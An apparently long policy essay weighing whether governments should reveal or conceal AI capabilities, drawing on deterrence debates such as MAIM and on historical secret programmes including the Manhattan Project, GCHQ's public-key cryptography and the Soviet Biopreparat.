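Whether a government gains more by revealing or concealing an AI ability seems to depend on the ability. A list of unknown flaws in a rival's software resembles CANOPY WING, since the rival could repair most of them soon after learning of them. A general ability to find new flaws is harder to counter because the rival doesn't know what to repair, so the government loses less by announcing it. The timing of the next move matters especially for a laboratory whose systems speed up its own research. Such a laboratory could reveal this year's model and lose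 little if next year's was almost finished.

### A worked example

A government benefits from revealing a capability when the gain from deterrence exceeds what it loses as rivals defend against the capability and copy it sooner. Suppose that a government has built an AI system that can break into most military networks. Announcing it would deter attacks that would cost the country $60 billion (all figures here are invented). Rivals would also tighten their defences, which would reduce the system's value by $25 billion. If they already know that such systems work, perhaps because companies sell weaker ones, the announcement would speed up their programmes only slightly, costing the government $10 billion. The government would gain $60 billion and lose $35 billion, so it should announce the system.

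Now suppose that the main rival had put the odds that such a system was possible at only 30 percent and had decided not to try building one. After the announcement, it decides to try, with a 50 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the first government loses an advantage worth $140 billion. The expected loss from imitation is now 0.5 × $140 billion, or $70 billion, which brings the total loss to $95 billion. The government should keep quiet, even though the announcement would reveal nothing about how the system works.

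That conclusion depends on how long the secret would otherwise last. If there is an 80 percent chance that the rival will soon learn from someone else that such systems work, the announcement accounts for only the remaining 20 percent of the imitation loss, or $14 billion. The total loss falls to $39 billion, and announcing is again the better choice. With these figures, silence is better only if the government puts the chance of the rival finding out anyway below 50 percent. A government running a project alongside private AI companies could rarely be confident that the chance is that low.

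Governments can reduce some of these losses by showing what a system does and hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth worked while, according to an architect of the deception, the Pentagon fed them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built a system to counter stealth. But hiding the method gives less protection against imitation when a rival is mainly unsure whether the goal can be reached. *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* (2020), an exchange between David Allison and Stephen Herzog on one side and Green and Long on the other, covers the risk that revealed technology spreads.

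### The threat of sabotage

A government close to superintelligence might fear that its rivals will try to stop it, which would be worse than being imitated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that they would try. Sole control of superintelligence would probably bring lasting dominance, and the major powers know this, so each will watch the others and disable any project that gets too close. They might use cyberattacks or, at the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. Since every government can foresee this, each has reason to hold back. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and describes it as the powers' default situation. It argues that even a secret project in the desert would not escape MAIM, because satellites would easily spot the site.

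If they are right, a government has a strong motive to hide its progress but little chance of hiding the project. It also has a reason to disclose some things. The three authors want states to be able to tell a threatening project from a data centre that runs ordinary consumer services, and the owner of a harmless data centre would benefit from helping rivals tell the difference.

Jason Ross Arnold replied in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that rivals would often misread what they saw. Chips, compute and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than American ones. A breakthrough could also come faster than intelligence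 services can report it, and the work may be spread across a dozen or more laboratories. Spying on a project can look like an attempt to steal from it, which makes the rivalry more dangerous. Arnold added that a government afraid of sabotage might spread false information to understate its progress.

Mistakes in either direction could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a superintelligence project, and recommend sabotage. They might also miss a powerful new model design. In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes the related objection that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a project. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended deterrence against its critics and proposed additional measures to stabilise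 it.

The disagreement about secrecy is smaller than it looks. Hendrycks and his co-authors have a good case that rivals would notice a very large project, and Arnold has a good case that rivals could not tell how far it had got. A project's existence could therefore become known while its capabilities stayed secret. That may be the worst combination for the state running it, because rivals would know where to strike but would have to guess whether they needed to.

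Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone would strike soon. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if rivals could see an intelligence explosion under way, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. A government would therefore have a strong reason to hide an intelligence explosion, regardless of who pays.

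Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that secrecy fails a government racing to build superintelligence whether or not its security is good. They grant the racers' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. If foreign spies can get into the project, the rival copies the work and keeps up. If they can't, the rival faces a lead it cannot match and has reason to attack before the project is finished. The government could avoid this by misleading the rival about how close it was, but Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, given the energy, construction, supplies and researchers involved. Very tight security would also concentrate the project in a few places, where one attack could destroy more of it.

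The dilemma depends on the assumption that superintelligence would undermine nuclear deterrence. If it brought a large advantage but left deterrence intact, a rival that failed to steal it might accept being behind for a while, as countries usually have with new weapons.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would rather hold back together than race, if each could trust the other. In their illustrative payoffs, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a government that races alone gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A government then does best to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is greater than one in nine. If racing alone got 9 instead of 2, that chance would have to be greater than one in two. Secrecy makes such trust difficult, because a government that sees no sign of a rival's project cannot tell whether the rival is holding back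 or hiding it well. A government that had decided not to build superintelligence would therefore have a reason to let others inspect its data centres.

### Public trust

Secrecy could also damage a project at home. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that people adopt a technology when they understand its risks and believe the benefits are greater. In their view, a secret, centralised military project would confirm the public's suspicions about AI, which would probably lead to heavy regulation and slow adoption. They compare this to nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared invisible radiation.

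A government that wanted an AI project for prestige would rather copy the Apollo programme, which put Americans on the Moon, than the Manhattan Project, because a secret project would impress few people. Both programmes cost taxpayers about 0.4 percent of national income a year each, equivalent to roughly $100 billion today. But Apollo was civilian and public, and it won the United States admiration abroad.

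Katzke and Futerman's more basic worry is that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have overwhelming power over their own country as well as foreign ones. A small group could more easily carry out a coup, and if the project had been built quickly and in secret, the public would have had no say in how to prevent one.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than the argument it supports, because reactor accidents and construction costs also turned people against nuclear power, and nobody can say how much of the distrust came from wartime secrecy. The objection also depends on what the project is for. A government needs the public's trust if it wants hospitals, schools and small businesses to use its AI, but an intelligence agency that wants a hacking tool needs much less. Even in the first case, the public mainly needs to know the project's purpose, its risks and who is in charge, and a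 government could explain all of that without publishing test scores.

### A Chinese model known only by rumour

A government that worries less about public opinion might choose secrecy more readily. *China's Mythos Moment*, written in the summer of 2026 for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes a fictional example. In the scenario, the Chinese company Z.ai builds a model, GLM 6, that matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking. Beijing already requires companies to hand over new models before release, and its security services decide to keep this one. Z.ai sells the public a weakened version and still looks like a normal laboratory. Reuters learns about parts of the deal, but outsiders have no proof that the hidden model is unusually capable until a series of cyberattacks begins.

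The imaginary government's choice fits the trade-off described earlier. Anthropic has already told the world that a model like Mythos is possible, so Beijing would lose little to imitators by announcing GLM 6. It stays silent because it expects to gain more from breaking into unprepared networks than from frightening anyone, and an announcement would prompt its targets to improve their defences.

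Three of ChinaTalk's writers put the chance of such an outcome at 10, 15 and 20 percent. Two of them expect China's leaders to doubt that state control would produce better models than private companies do. A fourth, Irene Zhang, put it at 45 percent. Zhang notes that China built its first nuclear weapons and satellite in secret, and thinks a model is in many ways easier to hide than a factory, since no outsider has a confident estimate of how much compute China has or how it is used. Zhang's main doubt is about staff. China has a limited number of star AI researchers, who form a close circle, and many of them have worked or studied abroad. Beijing would probably be wary of bringing some of them into a secret project, but could not build it without them.

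## The closest historical case: the Manhattan Project

The United States built its first nuclear weapons in secret, as China later did. By the end of the Second World War it had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb, and almost none of the members of Congress who voted for the money knew what it was for. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, compares this with the roughly $300 billion the country spent on the war, which makes the bomb a little under 1 percent of the total. The figures in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, $20 billion out of $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, give about 0.6 percent.

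About four fifths of the money went to industrial sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium, and Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium. Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, received only 4 percent, according to *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). The workforce peaked at around 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans. The National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project* gives a total of more than 500,000 workers over five years. So by the end of the war, hundreds of thousands of people had worked on the project and left, most of them without learning what it was for.

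### Hiding the money

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the government's wartime research, asked President Roosevelt to decide whether to go beyond a feasibility study and build bombs. Bush thought the work would cost $400 million. He advised Roosevelt to ask Congress for the $315 million still needed as money the president could spend at his discretion, because defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, found from Bush's other letters that he also doubted any committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction.

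Secrecy protected the Manhattan Project from congressional committees that might have leaked information useful to Germany, but also from committees that might have done their job by refusing the money. It also hid the error in Bush's estimate. The final cost was five times what he had told Roosevelt, and few people outside the project could object as the total rose.

The first money came from discretionary funds that Roosevelt controlled, and later money from the army's general appropriation for its engineers. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, this worked only while the sums stayed modest. By early 1944 officials expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and they decided they would have to tell a few legislators why.

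On 18 February 1944 Bush, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army Chief of Staff General George Marshall briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and both parties' House leaders. Stimson covered the project's history and cost, Bush explained the science and the bomb's likely power, and Marshall described how it might help win the war. In June Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators. The legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

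Congress then voted $800 million under the phrase "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a New York Times reporter who reconstructed the episode, said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members knew what the phrase covered. One senator was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody questioned the clause.

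The secret nearly got out anyway. Rayburn later told a historian that he had seen one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did.

### Members who asked questions

The informed leaders could prevent a debate about the money, but they couldn't stop their colleagues from hearing about the project. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, explained why in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), dated 25 February. The project employed 120,000 people, had trouble finding enough labour and had "an air of mystery", so constituents talked about it to their representatives. Members had heard rumours of great waste and expensive housing. Patterson reported a "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress about the project's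 size and cost, and about the lack of official information on its nature.

Senator Harry Truman chaired a committee that investigated waste in war spending. When the committee decided to visit Hanford, the War Department refused. Truman still gained some understanding of the project's goal, and according to Wellerstein he leaked it to a constituent.

Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was harder to put off. He inspected military sites at his own expense and, according to Edmondson, became suspicious of Oak Ridge because the army would not let him in. Patterson had talked him out of a visit about a year before writing the memo. In February 1945 Engel told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson said he did not know the nature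 of the project himself. Two weeks earlier, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, and declined to answer several other questions.

Patterson suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of what the army had spent on land, housing and roads, which would address the rumours of waste without revealing the project's purpose. Stimson and another member of the committee persuaded Engel not to object on the House floor by promising that he could visit part of the project. In May Engel and four colleagues spent two days at Oak Ridge and came back ready to support the next budget. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money, though Edmondson warns against taking everything Groves said at face value.

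By then the arrangement was becoming harder to sustain. Stimson and Groves had gone to Oak Ridge in April to prepare "for future trouble with Congressmen", and they expected more members to demand information. The war ended before it became clear how long Congress would keep funding a project that most of its members could not identify.

### What the workers knew and let slip

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The army divided the blueprints for its plants so that no one person could see what the whole would do. It told suppliers not to make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making.

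Many of the scientists hated compartmentalization. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that the country could have had the bomb 18 months earlier without it, because people in different compartments each held part of an idea and never put the parts together. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and compared the work to doing a very difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Groves believed that the policy made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Szilard's figure is one critic's estimate, but James Franck, a physicist who conceded that the army had to be strict, also thought the secrecy had wasted talent and time.

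Compartmentalization did not prevent leaks. According to the project's official history, as cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, counterintelligence agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people, about 100 cases of suspected espionage, and about 200 of suspected sabotage. They also took corrective action on more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material.

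Most of the leaks seem to have been accidents. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, which they contrasted with the greater power of God. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act. The 1,500 cases amount to about one for every 330 of the half a million workers. That is a good record, but investigators could only count the leaks they discovered.

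The official history describes both the 100 espionage cases and the 200 sabotage cases as "suspected", but *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (Batvinis, 2014) reproduces a New York Times article that describes the first group as confirmed and the second simply as acts of sabotage. The National Counterintelligence Center found no established case of sabotage by enemy agents. Somebody drove nails through the covering of vital electric cables at Oak Ridge, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees. In March 1945, one of the bomb-carrying balloons Japan had sent across the Pacific hit a power line and briefly shut down the Hanford reactors, though Japan apparently did not know they were there.

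### The press

American scientists began to censor themselves before the project existed. In 1940 a committee of the National Research Council persuaded most of them to withhold papers on uranium fission. But the lack of papers in the journals was itself a sign of secret research, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed it.

Newspapers were a bigger problem, because wartime censorship of the press was voluntary. In February 1943, Bush proposed that the Office of Censorship ask editors to avoid the subject. Groves and the head of army intelligence hesitated, fearing that this would do more harm than good by telling every newsroom in the country which words mattered. They agreed when an official of the censorship office, a former newspaper editor, insisted that nothing else would work. On 28 June 1943, Byron Price, the office's director, asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing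 about atom smashing, atomic energy or atomic fission, about the military use of radioactive materials, or about a list of elements that included uranium.

The censors allowed some coverage. At Hanford the army had taken land from about 1,200 residents, some of whom went to court, and for local papers to ignore this would have looked stranger than reporting it. The army therefore allowed local stories that did not mention the site's purpose or connect it to other sites. The Nuclear Museum quotes Colonel Franklin Matthias, who ran Hanford, as saying that newspapers kept quiet about the work in return for his promise to give them the story when it broke.

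Editors mostly complied, but late in 1943 a Washington Post columnist mentioned a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington state. At about the same time, Tennessee newspapers quoted a general who had said that the Oak Ridge site was secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship got both stories withdrawn before they had spread far.

The worst of the leaks came in March 1944, when John Raper of the Cleveland Press published a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico, based on rumours he had heard in Santa Fe. Raper named Los Alamos, described its guards and identified its director as J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom the headline called a second Einstein. He did not know what the scientists were making, but one of his guesses was a very large explosive. Groves tried to have Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but gave up when he learned that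 Raper was in his sixties. The army also persuaded Time magazine not to follow up the story.

In an interview on the New York station WQXR, Wellerstein said some major newspaper broke the atomic censorship rules every couple of weeks. The president of the University of California gave a speech about a secret laboratory working on a death ray that would end the war overnight. A German analyst who collected these stories could have worked out roughly what was happening and where. Apparently nobody did, partly because German and Japanese intelligence in the United States was poor and partly because the true reports were scattered among many false ones about other miracle weapons.

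### Soviet spies

Project officials expected Germany to spy on them and found no sign that it had, but they did find Soviet spies. In October 1942 a leading Communist on the West Coast advised a party member at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, which did research for the bomb, to keep his job so he could learn about the secret work there. He and others passed information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. American counterintelligence had noticed the leak by February 1943, and the laboratory dismissed the suspects. In 1944 investigators ended another leak at Berkeley and discovered that a Soviet agent had obtained a good deal of technical information from the project's laboratory in Chicago.

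Security officials missed the spies at Los Alamos, who did the most damage. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came with a British team, gave the Soviet Union much of the technical knowledge needed to build a bomb, including the design of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, who joined the laboratory at 18, separately told Soviet agents about implosion, the method of setting off that weapon by crushing a ball of plutonium with explosives. The Soviets could check each man's reports against the other's, although neither man knew the other was a spy. David Greenglass, an army sergeant, also passed on information. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950, but nobody prosecuted Hall, and the public did not learn about him until the 1990s.

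Officials believed they had stopped the spies, and wrote in the project's history that quick action in each case had "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, dates this passage to 1944. It may be later, because the New York Times dated the security report to December 1945, and the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* records that Groves commissioned the work only in late 1944. Either way, the officials were wrong. According to the Times article, they erred because they did not realise that the Soviet Union was determined to steal the bomb, but the arrests and dismissals at Berkeley and Chicago suggest that some officers did know this. Solving some cases probably made them too confident about the cases they had not solved.

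Groves also accepted some risks knowingly. Oppenheimer had donated to Communist causes and had Communist friends and relatives, and in June 1943 an army counterintelligence officer reported that he might still be connected with the Communist Party. Groves ordered his clearance the next month because he was "absolutely essential to the project". No evidence in this record suggests that Oppenheimer spied. But Groves usually chose speed or talent over security when they conflicted, and any government in a race would be tempted to do the same.

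### How the government ended the secret

The US government itself revealed the project. President Truman announced the bomb on 6 August 1945, the day it destroyed Hiroshima. On 12 August, the government published the Smyth Report, a technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Americans were astonished to learn of a secret project whose workforce and facilities were comparable in size to the car industry's, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

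Officials had planned this for well over a year. Bush and the chemist James Conant, another of the project's leaders, discussed a public report in March 1944, the month after they first let Rayburn into the secret, and Smyth agreed to write it that spring. They thought citizens needed some basic facts to make sensible decisions about atomic energy. Groves, by contrast, wanted a report to help protect the remaining secrets. Wellerstein (2017) explains in *The Smyth Report* that Groves feared hundreds of thousands of people would start talking once the war ended, and that those secrets would leak without a clear boundary. The public report set that boundary by establishing that workers could discuss anything in it, while the Espionage Act covered everything else.

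Some officials argued that publication would help the Soviet Union, and the British consented only under pressure. Truman made the final decision.

The Smyth Report disclosed much less than its length suggests. It could include only facts that were already known, were fairly obvious, or had "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic nuclear physics met this standard, but most of the engineering did not. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein 2012) describes how Groves and his advisers removed implosion, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry from the drafts. The report gave only two paragraphs to Hanford, which had used about a fifth of the project's resources. Smyth also left out the barriers that Oak Ridge used to separate uranium and the effect of xenon gas that had almost prevented the Hanford reactors from running.

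Groves asked Smyth to name more people in his report. He worried that scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would give away secrets after the war by claiming credit for their work. The desire for scientific credit that leads AI companies to publish proofs was therefore a security problem even in a project with no customers. Groves dealt with it by giving some of the credit himself.

Seventeen years later, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, an article for the International Atomic Energy Agency, Smyth considered whether he had told the world too much. He thought not. Physicists everywhere had known the principles of fission by 1940, but they did not know whether anyone could turn them into a practical weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it was possible, and Smyth called it "the great disclosure". He judged that published information and espionage had both mattered less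 to other countries than the basic principles and the certainty of success. Smyth had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but he pointed out that the United States never officially released information about the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union still built one quickly. That is fair evidence that hiding a method delays other countries very little. It does not test the effect of hiding that a weapon is feasible, because Truman had publicly announced the hydrogen bomb programme in 1950.

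### Which secrets lasted

Whether the Manhattan Project stayed secret depends on who was looking. The table describes the situation just before the bombing of Hiroshima. The feasibility row starts from 16 July 1945, when the first test explosion in New Mexico proved that the bomb worked.

| | Germany and Japan | Soviet Union | Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Kept, despite clues in newspapers | Lost by early 1943 | Many members knew of a huge secret project, and a few knew its purpose | Known near the sites as a mysterious war plant |
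| Feasibility | Kept from Japan. Germany had already surrendered | Probably lost | Kept from most members | Kept |
| Capability | Kept | Partly lost | Leaders had an early estimate of the bomb's power | Kept |
| Method | Kept | Largely lost | Kept | Kept |

The entry for Soviet knowledge of feasibility is a judgment call. Spies had described the bomb in detail before the test, and on 24 July Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin could have concluded from this that a bomb was feasible, but he did not yet have proof.

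The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked best against the Americans who were paying for the bomb and against Germany and Japan, which made little effort to find out about it. That is almost the reverse of what a security system should do. Wellerstein concludes that secrecy kept Congress and the American public out of the discussion, "but not Joseph Stalin".

After Hiroshima, everybody knew that the project existed, that it had succeeded, and roughly how powerful the bomb was. The government still kept the number of bombs secret and, officially, how to make them. The fact that a bomb was feasible, which matters most to a rival deciding whether to invest, stayed secret for three weeks after the test. The Manhattan Project therefore offers almost no evidence about whether a government could hide a success for years.

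It does offer evidence of what happens when that secret gets out. Soviet spies had been sending reports since early in the war, and the Soviet Union had a modest atomic programme of its own. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrenty Beria, his secret police chief, to build a bomb as fast as possible. Stalin already had much of the method, and he committed the country's full resources once he knew it would work. This is a real case of the treasury's calculation from the start of the report. The bomb's use against Japan also showed Stalin what such a weapon meant for the balance of power, so the proof that it worked was probably not his only reason.

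### Where the comparison with AI fails

Much of what protected the Manhattan Project came from its circumstances, which a government could not recreate by copying the project's organisation. The project remains a popular comparison for AI among officials. Gibbons recalls that Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

The project operated under wartime censorship. Price's request to editors was formally voluntary, and they regularly violated it even in the middle of a world war. They would have less reason to comply with such a request in peacetime. In 2026, American reporters revealed the NSA's secret pause on cryptography research within a month or two.

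Patriotism also did much to keep the project secret. Officials wrote in the project's history that the case for secrecy rested largely on "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men", and on denying information to the enemy. Because of compartmentalization, they couldn't tell most workers what they were protecting, so they had to ask them to stay silent on trust. Workers with relatives at the front mostly agreed. Employees of an AI project in peacetime might be equally loyal, but they would have less reason to accept rules that nobody explained to them. Conviction can also lead people to reveal secrets, as it did with Fuchs and Hall, who both spied for political reasons.

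Congress might also be less cooperative. People on Capitol Hill told Edmondson that nothing similar could happen now, because a member who knew the secret would want the attention from revealing it. Edmondson was less sure, since senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet and few others would be told. The size of the budget may be a greater obstacle than the risk of a member leaking. The bomb took up less than 1 percent of an enormous war budget, while Aschenbrenner's Project would need trillions of dollars, far too much to hide in a vague clause of a peacetime bill.

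An AI project's rivals would be better informed than Germany and Japan were. Those countries had almost no working intelligence network in the United States, and Germany never seriously tried to build a bomb, so the Manhattan Project's success against them is little evidence of how it would have fared against a capable intelligence service that knew what to look for. The Soviet Union is a better guide to a modern rival, and it penetrated the Manhattan Project at three sites.

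A stolen AI model would also be more useful than a stolen bomb design. Even with the reports from Los Alamos, the Soviet Union needed four years and a vast industrial effort to make plutonium and assemble a weapon. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the finished system and need only enough computers to run it. An AI project whose weights were stolen would therefore lose far more of its lead than the United States did.

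An AI project's success would be easier to hide in one respect. Using an atomic bomb in 1945 meant revealing it, but a government could use an AI system for research or espionage without announcing that it had one. It could therefore try to keep a success hidden for much longer than the three weeks between the Trinity test and Hiroshima.

The largest difference is that private companies already sell AI. When Price sent his request in 1943, no firm sold atomic energy, and physicists had mostly stopped publishing about fission three years earlier. He could ask the press to avoid the entire subject because few readers had seen it outside a science column. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a general capability to the public for anyone to use and improve. A government that started an AI project now would be taking over a field whose main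 results its rivals have already read about, tested and in many cases paid to use.

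## Other secret state programmes and how they were exposed

In the early 1970s, three cryptographers at GCHQ, Britain's codebreaking and signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which now protects payments and messages across the internet. GCHQ did not disclose their work until 1997. The work needed only a few people and some paper, unlike the Manhattan Project, which needed huge factories and hundreds of thousands of workers.

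### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key to scramble and unscramble them, and somebody had to deliver it. According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, banks sent vetted riders around the country with padlocked briefcases, and the American government moved tons of keys around the world every day.

GCHQ asked James Ellis to look into the problem in the late 1960s. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a solution had seemed so clearly impossible that nobody had any reason to look for one. Then he came across a 1944 Bell Telephone report on protecting phone calls, which proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, but the receiver would know what had been added and could subtract it. The caller needed no key because the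 receiver did the scrambling. Ellis wondered in bed one night whether ordinary coded messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had proved that in theory they could.

Ellis wrote up his proof in January 1970. It used three enormous look-up tables that anybody could own. The recipient picks a secret number, looks it up in the first table and sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result together with the message in the second table and sends back the answer. The recipient then uses the answer and the secret number to look up the message in the third table. An eavesdropper with all three tables still lacks the secret number and cannot work it out if the tables are large and random enough. Nobody could build tables that large, so Ellis needed a formula that would do the same job, but he didn't know enough number theory to find one.

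Clifford Cocks found a way to do public-key encryption in 1973, about six weeks after joining GCHQ. Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* describes how a colleague explained the problem to him one afternoon and he worked out the basis of a solution overnight. Others at GCHQ had tried without success, and some thought the idea was crazy. Cocks believes it helped that he had not realised how many people had failed.

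In Cocks's method, the recipient chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Suppose the primes are 3 and 5, so the public number is 15, and the message is the number 7. The sender raises 7 to the 15th power, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, which is 13. The recipient uses the two primes to work out how to undo this. The recipient cubes 13 and divides by 5, which leaves a remainder of 2, then divides 13 itself by 3, which leaves a remainder of 1. The only number below 15 that leaves those two remainders is 7. Anyone can split 15 into 3 and 5, but splitting the product of two primes with hundreds of digits each is extremely hard.

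A couple of months after Cocks devised his scheme, Malcolm Williamson devised a different one. He later came up with a simpler scheme that lets two people agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send. GCHQ shared Cocks's idea with allied intelligence agencies but did not use it, because in the 1970s it would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow.

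Meanwhile, American academics had started on the same problem. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University presented the general idea at a conference in June 1976. That November they published a scheme almost identical to Williamson's simpler one, which he had thought of much earlier but written up only in August 1976. In April 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology circulated a variant of Cocks's method, now called RSA. Cocks learned about it from a copy of Scientific American he happened to read. Ellis's idea had stayed secret for about six and a half years and Cocks's method for less than three and a half.

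GCHQ's secrecy about public-key cryptography is less impressive than the 1997 disclosure date suggests. In 1976 outsiders learned that the technique was possible, and within a year they knew how to do it. For the next two decades, GCHQ concealed only that its own staff had invented it first.

Even GCHQ's work leaked a little. Rumours about it circulated for years, and academics who worked with Cocks would ask him about it, which he found awkward. When Diffie met Ellis in 1982, Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did", according to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, but would not say more.

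GCHQ nearly announced the discovery in 1987. Singh explains that under Margaret Thatcher's government, the agency was looking for customers beyond the armed forces and diplomats, and an announcement would have improved its reputation with them. So even a secret state agency felt some commercial pressure to reveal what it could do. But that year Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his embarrassing memoirs, *Spycatcher*, and GCHQ became more cautious and kept the work classified for another decade. It released the story because Cocks was going to speak at a conference on public-key cryptography and expected the audience to ask whether he had worked on the early versions.

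The secrecy gained Britain little, since GCHQ did not use the invention while it was secret. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argued that the agency had discovered the mathematics without understanding its significance. Armies pass keys down a chain of command and seldom need to exchange secrets with strangers, as businesses constantly do. Ellis and Cocks both describe the cost of distributing keys as the reason for the work, so Schneier went too far in writing that the British did not see their invention as a way to manage keys. His point about digital signatures, which let a stranger check who sent a message, seems fairer, because the idea apparently never occurred to anyone at GCHQ.

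A government AI laboratory that discovered a more efficient way to train models would have a similar secret, small enough for a few people to keep. GCHQ's lead lasted only a few years even though, as Cocks recalls, hardly anyone outside government worked on cryptography then. Thousands of people outside government now work on training AI models, so a similar lead in AI would probably be shorter.

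### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a much larger programme for longer. In 1974, two years after countries agreed on a convention banning biological weapons, it created Biopreparat, an agency that appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Biopreparat eventually employed 30,000 to 40,000 people, many of them working to make plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases more useful as weapons. Alibek, its first deputy chief from 1988 to 1992, writes in *Biohazard* that it had more than forty sites across Russia and Kazakhstan.

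Biopreparat had a good cover story because much of it was true. It made vaccines and antibiotics, and by 1988 it controlled Soviet production of both and was dealing with Western drug companies. Engineers had designed several of its factories to make civilian products in peacetime and weapons in wartime. The same tanks can grow bacteria for either purpose, so foreign analysts could not tell from overhead images what the buildings were for. A state could similarly run a secret AI project in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers.

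The Soviet biological weapons programme also relied on compartmentalization. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that a few party leaders and generals made the most important decisions, and that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about them. In practice, military scientists shared some of this information with their civilian colleagues while working with them or relaxing afterwards. The civilians stayed quiet for years, then told historians after the Soviet Union collapsed.

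The West had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Many Western analysts did not believe this, but they could not tell from the accident how large the programme was or what else it involved.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, supplied much of that information when he defected to Britain in October 1989. According to Wright's obituary *Vladimir Pasechnik* (2001), he described a network of secret laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. The programme was about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected. Biopreparat had therefore kept much of its capability secret for 15 years, even though other governments suspected the Soviet Union of violating the convention.

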